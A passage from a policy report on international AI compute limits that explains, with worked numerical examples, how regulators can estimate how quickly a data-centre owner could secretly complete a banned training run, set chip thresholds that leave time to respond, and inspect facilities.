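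The reason for that doubt matters more to an assessor than the forecast does. The organisers of volunteer runs are limited by a lack of chips rather than by link speed. A large company or government that already controls hundreds of thousands of chips doesn't need to recruit volunteers, so the small size of these runs is weak evidence about what it could do.

### Company networks

Large companies don't have to rely on the internet to connect their sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from training that big cloud companies run across their own clusters. These companies can afford private fibre, and with enough of it they can exchange full updates at every step with almost no loss in quality.

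AI companies have trained models across separate sites for some time. Google trained the first Gemini model across several data centres, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, and divided the data for Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. Transformer also cites the analyst Dylan Patel's figure of more than $10 billion for Microsoft's fibre contracts. Microsoft plans a network of large AI sites in different regions, including Fairwater in Wisconsin. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training across 1,000 kilometres. The 96% figure for that test comes from *Decentralized AI Training* in AIGazine, a minor outlet that attributes it to Nvidia's developer blog.

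In Google's 2026 test, which had no such fibre, the researchers spread a training run over the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains, using only the connections already available. When the sites exchanged data infrequently, the run went about as fast as one in a single place. Ordinary training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, although the Google team calls that comparison somewhat contrived, since nobody would plan a big ordinary run without reserving better links.

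Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger design. It places 23 data centres beside American gas power plants with spare capacity and joins them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Together they would draw 10 gigawatts and train a model of 72 trillion parameters with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days. A full set of 16-bit changes to the model's parameters is 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. Sending it at 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) per second takes 0.19 seconds, and the signal's travel time brings the total to about 0.22 seconds. Each training step takes nearly five seconds, so the exchange would add at most 5% to the training time.

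The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Nobody has tried anything on this scale. Epoch AI's older *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* concluded that a three-month run could not efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, even with well-connected chips, because moving data would take too long. The newer design avoids this limit by assuming that much larger batches of data per step will work, which is an extrapolation. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can find the power, because a private network adds permits, engineering work and points of failure.

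### Which chips to count as one facility

If separate sites can train one model, an assessor has to decide which chips to add together before calculating how fast they could do it. Take an invented country with 150,000 H100s and an agreement that forbids runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Company A has 40,000 chips at one campus and 30,000 at another, joined by its own fibre. Company B has 50,000 at a single site and rents them all to A. Company C has 30,000 in sixty small sites. Apart from A's fibre, every link runs at 10 gigabits per second. At 40% utilisation, and before any loss from the links, the answers are:

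| What the assessor adds together | Largest total | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips at one site | 50,000 | 58 | Misses sites that can work together |
| Chips with fast links | 70,000 | 42 | Misses training over slower links |
| Chips with one owner | 70,000 | 42 | Misses rented chips |
| Chips in one country | 150,000 | 19 | Assumes that one run could use every chip |

Counting by site is easiest because an inspector can see where a site ends. But sites that each obey a limit can together exceed it, as in the opening section's example. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also raises this problem, and *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that a run spread across sites need not show up as a concentrated load on the power supply. No public run over the internet has come near the frontier, so for now the problem mainly concerns companies and governments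 with several large sites.

A test based on link speed would count A's two campuses as one site. If the assessor also checks who controls the links, the test ignores fast links between two rival companies in one building, which would never use them for a joint run. Its weakness is that the speed needed for joint training keeps falling. With exchanges every 100 steps at 4 bits, the 10 gigabit-per-second link between A and B would keep the chips computing 79% of the time, but the link is slower than both the 25 and the 100 gigabits per second in the legal definitions described earlier. An owner may also be able to lease more link capacity within weeks.

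Counting chips by owner is practical because the assessor can use company accounts and chip sales, and it would find all sixty of C's sites. But it gives the wrong answer for the other two companies in the example. It credits B with 50,000 chips that B can't use without breaking a contract, and it credits A with only 70,000 when A can use 120,000, enough to reach the limit in 24 days. Counting all the chips that one organisation can assign to a job within the stated time, whether it owns or rents them, would be more accurate. The assessor would then need to see rental contracts, including those for chips abroad.

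A count by country suits an agreement between governments, since a government may be able to order its companies to cooperate. But it overstates what the country could do at short notice, because some chips will be busy with work that nobody wants to interrupt and some companies will resist. A country with a large AI industry would exceed almost any cap on its total, so the count can't show whether that country is complying. The count also leaves out chips that the country's companies rent abroad.

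Slower links reduce the national total only modestly. If A's campuses work together at 96% of full speed and the other chips at 79%, the 150,000 chips do the work of about 130,000, and the run takes 22 days instead of 19. Counting the whole country instead of only the largest site changes the answer far more, from 58 days to 22. An assessor short of time should therefore find out who can direct the chips before measuring the links between them.

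Small sites matter most when they are the only ones outside inspection. At 79% of full speed, C's sixty sites would take 123 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP on their own. Epoch AI's estimate of the loss in quality implies that the resulting model would be about as good as one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a single site. Inspectors would have a chance of noticing within those 123 days, but only if they added the sixty sites together, since a site with 500 chips would need almost 16 years to reach the limit alone.

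An assessor can't list every group of chips, and still has to leave out those too small to matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only thousands of chips in use for several months, including large, decentralised collections as well as hidden data centres. Five thousand H100s can do about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, so that scope suits a limit of around 10²⁵. If the limit were 10²⁴, about 325 H100s could reach it in the same time, and the assessor would have to add up much smaller groups.

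## Calculating surge capacity and breakout time

Once an assessor knows which chips could work together and how soon each upgrade could finish, they can do the remaining work in a spreadsheet with one row per day. The arithmetic is simple, but a growing cluster behaves differently from a fixed one, and some inputs affect the result much more than others.

### The procedure

Day 0 is the day the owner decides to break the limit. For each day after that, the assessor takes four numbers from the inventory and the upgrade times: how many chips the owner has on site, how many the power supply can run, how many the cooling can handle and how many the network can join into one job. As in the inventory, the smallest of them sets the size of the cluster:

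working chips on day *t* = smallest of (chips available, chips powered, chips cooled, chips networked)

The assessor has to make this comparison for every day, because the tightest limit can change. Chips may be the tightest limit in the first month and power in the third.

The next step converts chips into a computing rate:

surge capacity on day *t* = working chips × rate per chip × utilisation

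An assessor checking a site against a limit on the theoretical rate, like the one in the revoked American order, leaves out utilisation, as the opening example did. For breakout time it has to stay in. Adding up the days then gives the total:

total compute by day *T* = 86,400 × sum of surge capacity from day 1 to day *T*

Breakout time is the first *T* at which this total reaches the forbidden amount.

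If several sites could train one model, the assessor finds the lowest limit at each site before adding the sites together. Suppose one site has 20,000 chips but power for 10,000, and another has 10,000 chips and power for 20,000. Together they can run 20,000 chips, not 30,000, unless the owner moves some chips to the second site. The assessor then reduces the total to allow for slow links between the sites.

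The results are easier to check in *chip-days*, the work one chip does in a day. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 3.42 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.92 million chip-days. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 supports the 40% figure. According to Epoch AI, it used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, which works out to 1.15 million chip-days at an average utilisation of about 41%.

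### Four schedules for one site

The site in the inventory has 10,000 H100s, and its owner can obtain 90,000 more. With the estimated upgrade times, the cluster would grow to 12,000 chips after three weeks, 20,000 after five months and 86,000 after eleven months. The owner would reach 10²⁶ FLOP after about 208 days, months before the largest expansion was ready.

Now suppose the owner is better prepared, with all 90,000 chips in storage and the cooling, switches and rack power for them already installed. Technicians connect 1,000 chips a day from day 30 and reach a total of 100,000 on day 120. This is fast, but xAI briefly connected chips more than three times as fast at Colossus 1.

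| Schedule | Chips working at the end | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips | 10,000 | 292 days |
| 1,000 more a day from day 30, training throughout | 73,000 | 93 days |
| The same growth, but training starts on day 120 | 100,000 | 149 days |
| The same growth, stopped by a 50 MW power limit | 35,700 | 113 days |

The top figure is 2.92 million chip-days divided by 10,000 chips. With growth, the cluster completes 300,000 chip-days in the first 30 days. After *s* more days it has 10,000 + 1,000*s* chips and has completed another 10,000*s* + 500*s*² chip-days. The total reaches 2.92 million when *s* is 63, which is day 93. By then 73,000 chips are working, and the remaining 27,000 arrive too late to contribute. The owner does half of the work in the last 24 days.

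If training waits until day 120 for the full cluster of 100,000 chips, it takes another 29 days and finishes on day 149. An owner could finish sooner by starting with fewer chips. Even if the number of chips had to stay the same throughout the run, training could finish as early as day 128 by starting on day 74 with 54,000 chips. An assessor who used 149 days for a run that can't grow would overstate the time by three weeks.

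Developers can usually enlarge a run while it is under way. The common method, described in *LiveR* (2026), is to pause training and relaunch it with the new number of chips, which delays the run by some minutes. Reflection AI's engineers changed the layout of the training chips several times during one run without losing progress (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In an earlier stage, a typical restart delayed training by about an hour, including the time the chips took to get back to full speed. With a delay of that length, restarting every day to add 1,000 chips would set the invented site back by less than two days in total.

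A tenfold expansion may waste more chip time than the restarts alone would. *ElasWave* (2025), a system for training on a changing set of chips, keeps the amount of data per step constant so that the model develops as it would have on a fixed cluster. If an owner did the same with ten times as many chips, each chip would do a tenth as much work between exchanges of data, so utilisation would probably fall.

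### Why cutting the power by two thirds costs only 20 days

At 1.4 kW per chip, 100,000 H100s need 140 MW. A 50 MW limit stops growth at about 35,700 chips but raises the breakout time only from 93 days to 113.

The 50 MW limit has no effect until day 56, because the site has fewer than 35,700 chips before then. By that day the cluster has completed 888,000 chip-days and has 2.03 million left. With full power it would keep growing, average 54,400 chips and finish in 37 more days, while with 50 MW it would stay at 35,700 chips and take 57 more days. The run would have ended before the last 27,000 chips started, so the power for them makes no difference.

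Tighter power limits lengthen the breakout time much more. At 25 MW, the cluster stops growing at 17,900 chips and the breakout time rises to 179 days. A limit also has more effect when the forbidden run is larger. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the cluster would spend most of its time at full size, so a 50 MW limit would raise the breakout time from 360 days to about 850.

The allowance of 1.4 kilowatts is also somewhat low. At Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 kilowatts for each H100, 50 MW would run only 29,400 chips, and the breakout time would be 126 days.

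### Which assumption matters most

An assessor can find out which inputs most need checking by changing one at a time and holding the rest fixed. The baseline here is the 93-day schedule, with 40% utilisation, H100s throughout and the first new chips on day 30.

| Input changed | New value | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 56% | 81 days |
| Utilisation | 20% | 126 days |
| First new chips | Day 21 | 85 days |
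| First new chips | Day 150 | 194 days |
| First new chips | Day 360 | 292 days |
| Type of new chip | GB200 | 72 days |
| Type of new chip | Half as fast as an H100 | 114 days |

The utilisation values come from measured runs. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on 128 H100s, while *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports medians of about 19–21% on up to 400. Both clusters are much smaller than the invented site. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that utilisation tends to fall as a cluster grows, and gives a target of more than 40% as a rule of thumb.

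On a fixed cluster, halving utilisation doubles the breakout time, from 292 days to 585. On the growing cluster, it adds only 33 days, because the remaining work is done at the end, when many more chips are available.

The arrival date of the first new chips affects the breakout time by far the most. The dates in the table are low, central and high estimates for filling spare racks in a working site, and the breakout time varies by more than 200 days across them. In the slowest case, the existing chips finish the run before any new ones arrive. An assessor with a spare week would do better to count the chips and switches in the owner's warehouse than to refine the utilisation estimate.

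The date the existing chips start training matters much less. If the owner needed ten days to move them from inference, the breakout time would rise from 93 days to just over 94. On a site that doesn't grow, the same delay would add the full ten days.

*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) gives each processor in Nvidia's GB200 system a peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, about two and a half times the H100's. If every new chip were a GB200 processor, the run would take 72 days, assuming the same utilisation on both types of chip. That assumption may be too generous. Reflection AI reached 21% utilisation on the similar GB300, though its model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, which tends to lower utilisation. With the new chips at 21% and the old ones at 40%, the breakout time would be 86 days.

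If the rule counts every operation equally, training at 8 bits would bring the run to the limit in 69 days without newer chips, though it would not necessarily make the model better.

### Stating a range

No single figure can express this much uncertainty. Suppose an assessor knows that the site has room for 90,000 more chips but not whether the owner has them in storage. A statement of the range might look like this:

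| Case | Utilisation | First new chips | Type of new chip | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 56% | Day 21 | GB200 | 56 days |
| Central | 40% | Day 150 | H100 | 194 days |
| Slow | 20% | Day 360 | H100 | 418 days |

The assumptions belong beside the results, so that an owner can dispute a particular number and an inspector can check it. An average of the cases would be less useful. If the chips are either in the warehouse or a year away, the breakout time is either about 93 days or about 292, not the average of 192.

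The fast and slow cases are both unlikely, because each needs every input to push the breakout time in the same direction. An assessor who wants a narrower range can have a computer draw each input at random a few thousand times, then report the breakout time that nine out of ten results exceed. This works well for matters of chance, such as how often chips fail, but badly for the owner's decisions, since someone planning a violation would pick a moment when the chips had arrived and the switches were in place. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) raises a similar worry that, under an agreement with a fixed end date, developers who expect no renewal could spend the last months preparing.

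A regulator therefore has good reason to plan around the fast end for anything the owner controls. Overestimating the breakout time is also worse than underestimating it, because a prohibited run may finish before anyone responds, whereas an estimate that is too short only leads inspectors to make some unnecessary visits. If the regulator plans around the central case and that case is a true median, half of all violators would finish sooner than planned for.

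Taken too far, this reasoning would lead the regulator to treat every large building as an emergency. It can avoid this by dropping fast-case assumptions that have little support. For example, *Deep Ignorance* measured 56% utilisation on 128 chips, but nobody has shown that tens of thousands of chips can sustain that rate. At 40%, the fast case becomes 64 days, which is still a third of the central figure. Most of the difference between the two comes from the stored chips, and an inspection could show whether they exist.

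Any estimate also needs a date, because breakout time shrinks as chip stocks grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that pause AI development while their chip stocks keep doubling every six months. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would catch up with the leader in 12 months. If it resumed a year into the pause, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months. The paper presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any real country. The fall would be steeper for a single site and a fixed compute limit. An owner who lawfully doubled a 10,000-chip cluster every six months would cut its breakout time from 292 days to 73 within a year.

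### What the formula leaves out

The formula accounts for hardware failures only if its utilisation figure does. Llama 3.1's 41% is an average over the whole run, so it includes interruptions, while a figure for steady running does not. Reflection AI trained the first version of its model on 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days and recovered from interruptions 103 times. Only 77% of those 21.9 days went into work that survived in the final model, partly because the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Slow restarts also lowered average utilisation from 21% to 18%. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of the chips' theoretical output over the whole period. If the invented site also achieved only 14%, its breakout time would be 151 days instead of 93.

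Clusters have the most trouble when they are new. In the last fifth of Reflection AI's run, after its engineers had installed a set of fixes, the share of productive time rose from 73% to 92%. Most of the chips at the invented site would be only weeks old when the run ended, so 73% is probably the better estimate. Reflection AI used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the main job and kept the other eight as spares, which ran less important work until they were needed. If the owner of the invented site kept the same share as spares, the run would take 98 days.

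The operator's skill affects the result by changing utilisation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning a job to randomly chosen machines in a 512-chip cluster can slow the job by a factor of two or three. A team that has never trained a large model might make several such mistakes, though a government could bring in engineers who have learned to avoid them elsewhere.

Very long training runs are possible in theory but rarely worth doing. Epoch AI assumes that runs last two to nine months and thinks it unlikely that any will exceed a year, because developers would rather start again with better methods. A commercial owner would therefore probably not begin the run that would take 585 days on 10,000 chips at 20% utilisation. Someone breaking a ban might, because they would have no faster option. If the ban had also slowed research into better methods, they would miss fewer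 improvements by committing to a long run.

A shortage of data can also prevent a training run, depending on the size of the model. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, 10²⁶ FLOP would train a model the size of Llama 3.1 on about 41 trillion tokens. Reflection AI used 23.8 trillion, so a well-organised developer could plausibly collect 41 trillion. But Reflection AI's model uses only 23.4 billion parameters for each token, and training such a model with 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 710 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text, so an owner who wanted to use that much compute would have to train a larger model or repeat and generate data.

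### Models that already exist

All the calculations so far assume that training starts from nothing. If the owner has a stored model and the rule counts its earlier training, the amount left to do is:

remaining compute = forbidden total − compute already used

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, a supplement to Anthony Aguirre's essay, counts in this way. The training compute of an adapted model includes everything that went into the original, as well as the later training and the preparation of its data. For the invented site and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the effect is large:

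| Compute already in the stored model | With 10,000 chips | With the growing cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 292 days | 93 days |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 146 days | 69 days |
| 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 29 days |

In the bottom row, the owner finishes before the first new chip is connected, so the estimate of room to grow is irrelevant. In that case, the assessor learns more from a record of past training than from a floor plan.

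The owner of a site with no history of training could start from a model trained elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the number of models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP at 50 to 100 by mid-2025, and developers have published the parameters of many of them. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would pass the agreement's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models in seven hours, well before inspectors could react to the first sign of a violation.

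Further training can still be a large job. After its initial training, Reflection AI ran about four weeks of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,500 chips, which used more than twice as many chip-days as the first stage. The model kept improving as the company used more compute, with no sign of levelling off. The growing cluster at the invented site could supply the equivalent chip time, adjusted for chip speed, in about 49 days.

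An assessor therefore needs to know what the rule is meant to prevent. If the rule limits the total compute used to train a model, the compute already used on a stored model shortens the breakout time by a known amount. If the rule is meant to prevent a certain level of ability, a strong stored model may need much less compute than the forbidden total to reach it, and nobody can calculate how much less from the number of chips and days alone. The assessor can list the models the owner holds or could download, and give a separate breakout time for the most advanced of them.

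## Setting a threshold that leaves time to respond

A regulator can turn an estimate of breakout time into a rule by requiring that governments always have time to stop a prohibited run before it finishes:

breakout time > detection + confirmation + decision + action + margin

Detection lasts from the owner's decision to break the limit until somebody notices. The rest of the breakout time is the *warning time*, and the other four items have to fit into it. If a run takes 93 days and inspectors notice it on day 60, the warning time is 33 days. The nuclear agency's one-month goal for bomb-ready metal, described earlier, does not guarantee any warning time, because the parts may be finished before the inspectors arrive.

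### How long each step takes

Nobody has measured these steps for an AI agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine what governments would do after detection. The MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets deadlines for several of the steps, but no government has tried to meet them.

How long detection takes depends on how closely a site is monitored. The draft provides for continuous checks on chips at declared sites, which might reveal a prohibited run within days. But governments update their chip registers only every 90 days, so an owner who brought in undeclared chips just after an update might go unnoticed for three months. At a hidden site, detection could take any length of time.

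To confirm a suspicion, a government first asks the other side, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it, compared with ten days for an answer under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the answer is unconvincing, the government can request a challenge inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours of the agreement's Executive Council approving the request. These steps could take about a week, and inspectors would then need more time to work out what thousands of chips had been doing.

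The decision is the step most likely to fail altogether. The draft requires consensus on the council, whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The earlier treaty text from *If Anyone Builds It* requires only a majority of a 15-member council.

At a monitored site, an owner who obeys can cut the power within hours. If the owner refuses, under the draft governments would try measures such as sanctions and visa bans before using force, except in an emergency. The precedents it cites vary widely in timing. In 1991 the United Nations set up a commission to disarm Iraq, and the bombing campaign over Iraq's failure to comply came in 1998. In June 2025 the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites nine days after Israel did, but the dispute over those sites had lasted for many years.

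The figures below are judgements for three situations:

| Step | Constant monitoring, owner obeys | Inspection every 90 days | Hidden site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Confirmation | 7 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Decision | 3 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Action | 1 day | 30 days | 60 days |
| Margin | 7 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Total | 21 days | 180 days | 360 days |

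The margin allows for errors in the breakout estimate. It also gives governments time to secure the partly trained model, which the owner could otherwise finish somewhere else.

### Working backwards to a number of chips

With the response time fixed, the regulator can calculate how large a site may be:

largest average number of chips = forbidden total ÷ (response time × work per chip per day)

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.92 million H100-days. Spread over 180 days, that is about 16,200 H100s. Other limits and response times give:

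| Forbidden total | 21 days | 180 days | 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,390 | 162 | 81 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13,900 | 1,620 | 810 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 139,000 | 16,200 | 8,100 |

Each figure is an average over the whole period and includes chips the owner could add. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP, the response takes 180 days, and a site has 10,000 H100s. Spare chips that could start on day 30 would run for 150 of the 180 days, so the site stays within the limit if the owner could add no more than about 7,500 of them.

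The invented site from the earlier sections also has 10,000 H100s. With the central upgrade times, it would average 13,100 chips over the 180 days and pass. If its owner had 90,000 more chips in storage, with cooling, switches and rack power ready, the site would average 62,500 and fail.

A low limit leaves too little time to respond at the largest sites. A cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, and no council could confirm a violation and agree on a response that fast. At such a site, the rule has to prevent a run that would exceed the limit from starting, by keeping chips switched off or checking each job before it runs.

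### Testing the 16-chip line

The MIRI draft agreement leaves 16 H100s unmonitored, requires approval for runs above 10²² FLOP and bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take about 18 days to reach the approval threshold and about five years to reach the ban. The draft's own figures are 7.3 days and two years, because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. On either set of assumptions, an owner could secretly complete a run that should have had approval, but a banned run would take years.

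One public critic argues that the threshold is far too low. The critic calculates that 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would take almost 2,000 years to match the largest known training runs, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Since those runs have caused no catastrophe, the critic would accept a cluster that took fifty years to match them. Even if training methods became ten times more efficient, this standard would allow 64 H100s. Another objection, a political one, is that the draft would ban training outright at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the European Union starts to impose extra duties on developers.

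MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* defends the low thresholds by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. Developers can predict how much adding compute will reduce a model's errors in predicting text, but only if methods and data stay the same, and it is hard to infer a model's abilities from those errors. MIRI compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. The draft adds that a threshold of 16 H100s would affect very few individuals, since that many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI would consider lowering the threshold to eight.

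The response-time test gives the critics some support. If the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP and a response takes 180 days, the test allows 162 H100s at 40% utilisation, or 65 on the draft's assumptions, so a single cluster of 64 would pass. But if clusters can work together, three clusters of 64 chips would be enough to exceed the allowance of 162, whereas it would take eleven clusters of 16. A low threshold therefore makes it harder to exceed the allowance by combining clusters that each fall below the threshold.

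The 16-chip threshold is weakest against further training of existing models, which the draft bans above 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s would reach that total in 183 days at 40% utilisation, barely longer than the response time, and in 73 days under the draft's assumptions. Halving the threshold to eight chips would extend the 73 days only to 146. The 16-chip threshold is also hard to enforce, since MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably.

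### How better methods erode a fixed line

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. Ho and colleagues (2024), whose estimate MIRI uses, estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of about three each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that required 10,000 H100s in 2022 and would have required only about 1,000 in 2024.

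At that rate, a training run that takes 16 H100s five years today would take them about 20 months after one year of progress. The run would use about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the draft's ban would no longer cover it, even though the model would be as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP today.

Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. The range that Ho and colleagues give for their own estimate runs from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, and MIRI says that more recent data point to a much faster trend. If AI systems take over more of the research, the gain could increase further. The table applies different rates to the 16-chip cluster, with tenfold as an illustration of a much faster trend:

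| Yearly gain | Time needed after one year | After two years | Falls below 180 days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 33 months | 19 months | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 20 months | 7 months | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | 11 months | 2 months | 17 months |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 18 days | 12 months |

Some of this erosion would happen before an agreement began, since MIRI imagines its agreement taking effect in one to two years. At a threefold yearly gain, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what takes 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ today. The training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which MIRI describes as near the frontier when it wrote, falls in that range. The draft agreement would slow later progress by restricting research on training methods and allowing only approved techniques in monitored runs. But researchers need far less equipment to work on an algorithm than to train a large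 model, so the research restrictions would be harder to enforce than limits on large training runs.

A threshold set in H100-equivalents accounts for faster chips, but not for the lower power use that makes hidden sites harder to find. Scher and Thiergart cite evidence that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. Better methods add a threefold gain, so the power needed to train a given model in a given time falls almost fivefold a year. A project that needs 10 MW today, about the smallest size that satellites detect reliably, would need about 2 MW next year and 0.4 MW the year after.

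Koopmanschap and Barten call the threshold at which a policy stops working its *enforcement breaking point*. Lower thresholds make it more expensive to keep monitored sites within the rules, but no particular size makes this impossible, because inspectors can monitor each chip individually. Tracking new chips also continues to work well as long as they come from a handful of factories. At much lower thresholds a secret chip factory might become feasible, but it would still be easier to find than the data centres that used its chips.

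Governments would first lose the ability to find hidden sites. Even with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, they would need to find sites with more than 8,100 H100s to have 360 days to respond, and detection gets much harder below about 10,000. They would need to find sites with more than 810 H100s for a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than 81 for 10²⁴ FLOP. With either of these lower limits, governments would therefore have to rely mainly on chip records, informants and intelligence rather than satellites.

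### One line, tiers, triggers and revision

A rule can use more than one threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts about 98 statements, and they generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose. They also agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

To compare designs, take an invented country with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and a response time of 180 days, which allows an average of 16,200 H100s:

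| Sites | H100s at each | Could they finish a run within 180 days? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 campuses | 60,000 | Yes |
| 6 growing sites | 8,000, plus 20,000 in storage that could start on day 30 | Yes, with an average of 24,700 |
| 10 full sites | 12,000, with no room for more | No |
| 30 linked sites with one owner | 1,000 | Yes, together, even at 79% of full speed |
| 50 separate sites | 1,000 | No |
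| 200 halls | None, but power is connected | No |

Forty of these sites need inspection. The designs would treat them as follows:

| Design | Caught needlessly | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| One line at 16,200 installed chips | None | 36 growing and linked sites |
| One line at 1,000 installed chips | 60 sites | None |
| Tiers | 60 sites declare, but none is inspected | None, if owners declare honestly |
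| Triggers without an inventory | Halls that request more power for other purposes | All 40, unless they order chips or power |

No design in the table finds an undeclared site. With the single high line, inspectors never visit a harmless building, but they miss nine-tenths of the sites that matter. With the low line, they miss none of those sites but also visit 60 harmless ones.

Under the tiered rule, every owner with at least 1,000 chips at a site declares them, along with spare chips, room to grow and links to other sites. Inspectors visit only sites that exceed 16,200 chips when the assessor includes those they could add or link. A third tier caps the four campuses, whose owners need approval to expand. Scher and Thiergart note that security cameras are much less intrusive than re-running an owner's work to check it, so a regulator could reserve the more intrusive checks for the higher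 tiers. The tiers depend heavily on honest declarations, and an owner near a boundary has a reason to understate how many chips the site could add or link.

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* already use tiers, requiring a licence for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and banning runs above 10²⁷. As calculated earlier, a cluster at the cap on computing rate would take almost eight years to reach the 10²⁷ limit under *A Narrow Path* and nine and a half months under *Keep the Future Human*. Both times are longer than a 180-day response if the cluster can't grow, but a threefold yearly gain would shorten these times to 180 days after about two and a half years under the first plan and five months under the second.

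Triggers can start the response before a run begins. The MIRI draft requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. Since installing them takes at least another three weeks, inspectors would have about five weeks before the new chips could start training. If a trigger removed the 90 days allowed for detection, only the 90 days for the response would remain, and the allowance in the invented country would double to about 32,500 H100s. Applications for grid power give even earlier notice because connections often take years, but they also come from factories, hospitals and ordinary data centres.

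Triggers detect only changes that require an order or an application. An owner can switch chips from inference to training, link existing sites or install stockpiled chips without either. Triggers are therefore most useful as an addition to tiers, where they show when a declaration is out of date.

Any of these designs also needs revision. After one year of threefold progress, the allowance in the invented country would fall from 16,200 H100s to 5,400. The ten full sites would then need inspection, although nothing in them had changed. A regulator who couldn't revise the allowance during the year would have to start it at 5,400 to stay safe until the end of the year. With three years between revisions, it would have to start at 600.

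The draft provides for review conferences every three years. That is too slow on its own, so the draft also lets the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends regular expert panels and points to the European Commission's power to update the AI Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval. It suggests choosing the new threshold by testing models on a broad set of tasks and adjusting it when a model matches an earlier score with less compute. Such tests would miss methods that a developer kept secret, and the paper calls for a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

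If governments can't agree on a revision, the draft would bring back the old, higher threshold. An emergency change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, and the United States or China could veto approval. If the threshold instead fell by a fixed factor each year unless the council voted to stop it, it would keep falling during a deadlock. Owners would also know years in advance when their sites would come under inspection.

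## Verifying a facility and making conversion slower

A threshold works only if a site still matches its owner's declaration long after the first visit. Inspectors therefore need an accurate first count and a way to notice changes. They also need time to respond, which an agreement can give them by making conversions slower.

### The baseline inspection

The owner declares what the site contains, in a format like the inventory shown earlier, and inspectors check the declaration. The hypothetical site has 10,000 H100s installed, another 10,000 in a warehouse, and enough network ports for 12,000.

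In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample of the declared chips. If 100 of 10,000 declared chips are missing and inspectors ask to see 300 chips, picked at random by serial number, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This sample can't reveal chips that the owner never declared. To find those, inspectors also pick chips from the racks, look them up in the declaration, and walk through every room that has power.

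Next they trace the cables to learn which chips can work together on one job, and record every fibre that leaves the building. An unlisted link to another site could matter more than a few unlisted chips, because it might connect a whole additional cluster.

Inspectors also fit their own power meter, since the owner controls the existing one. At Epoch AI's figure of 1.74 kilowatts per H100, the declared chips account for a peak load of about 17 MW. A reading of 25 MW would leave enough unexplained power for more than 4,000 additional H100s. But if the load varies by 5% with the weather and the workload, 500 extra chips would not stand out.

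Inspectors count the switches, pumps and power units in the warehouse as well as the chips, because stored switches could shorten one of the site's upgrades from five months to about one month. They also photograph the power cables, pipes and rack positions in empty halls so that a later team can see what has changed.

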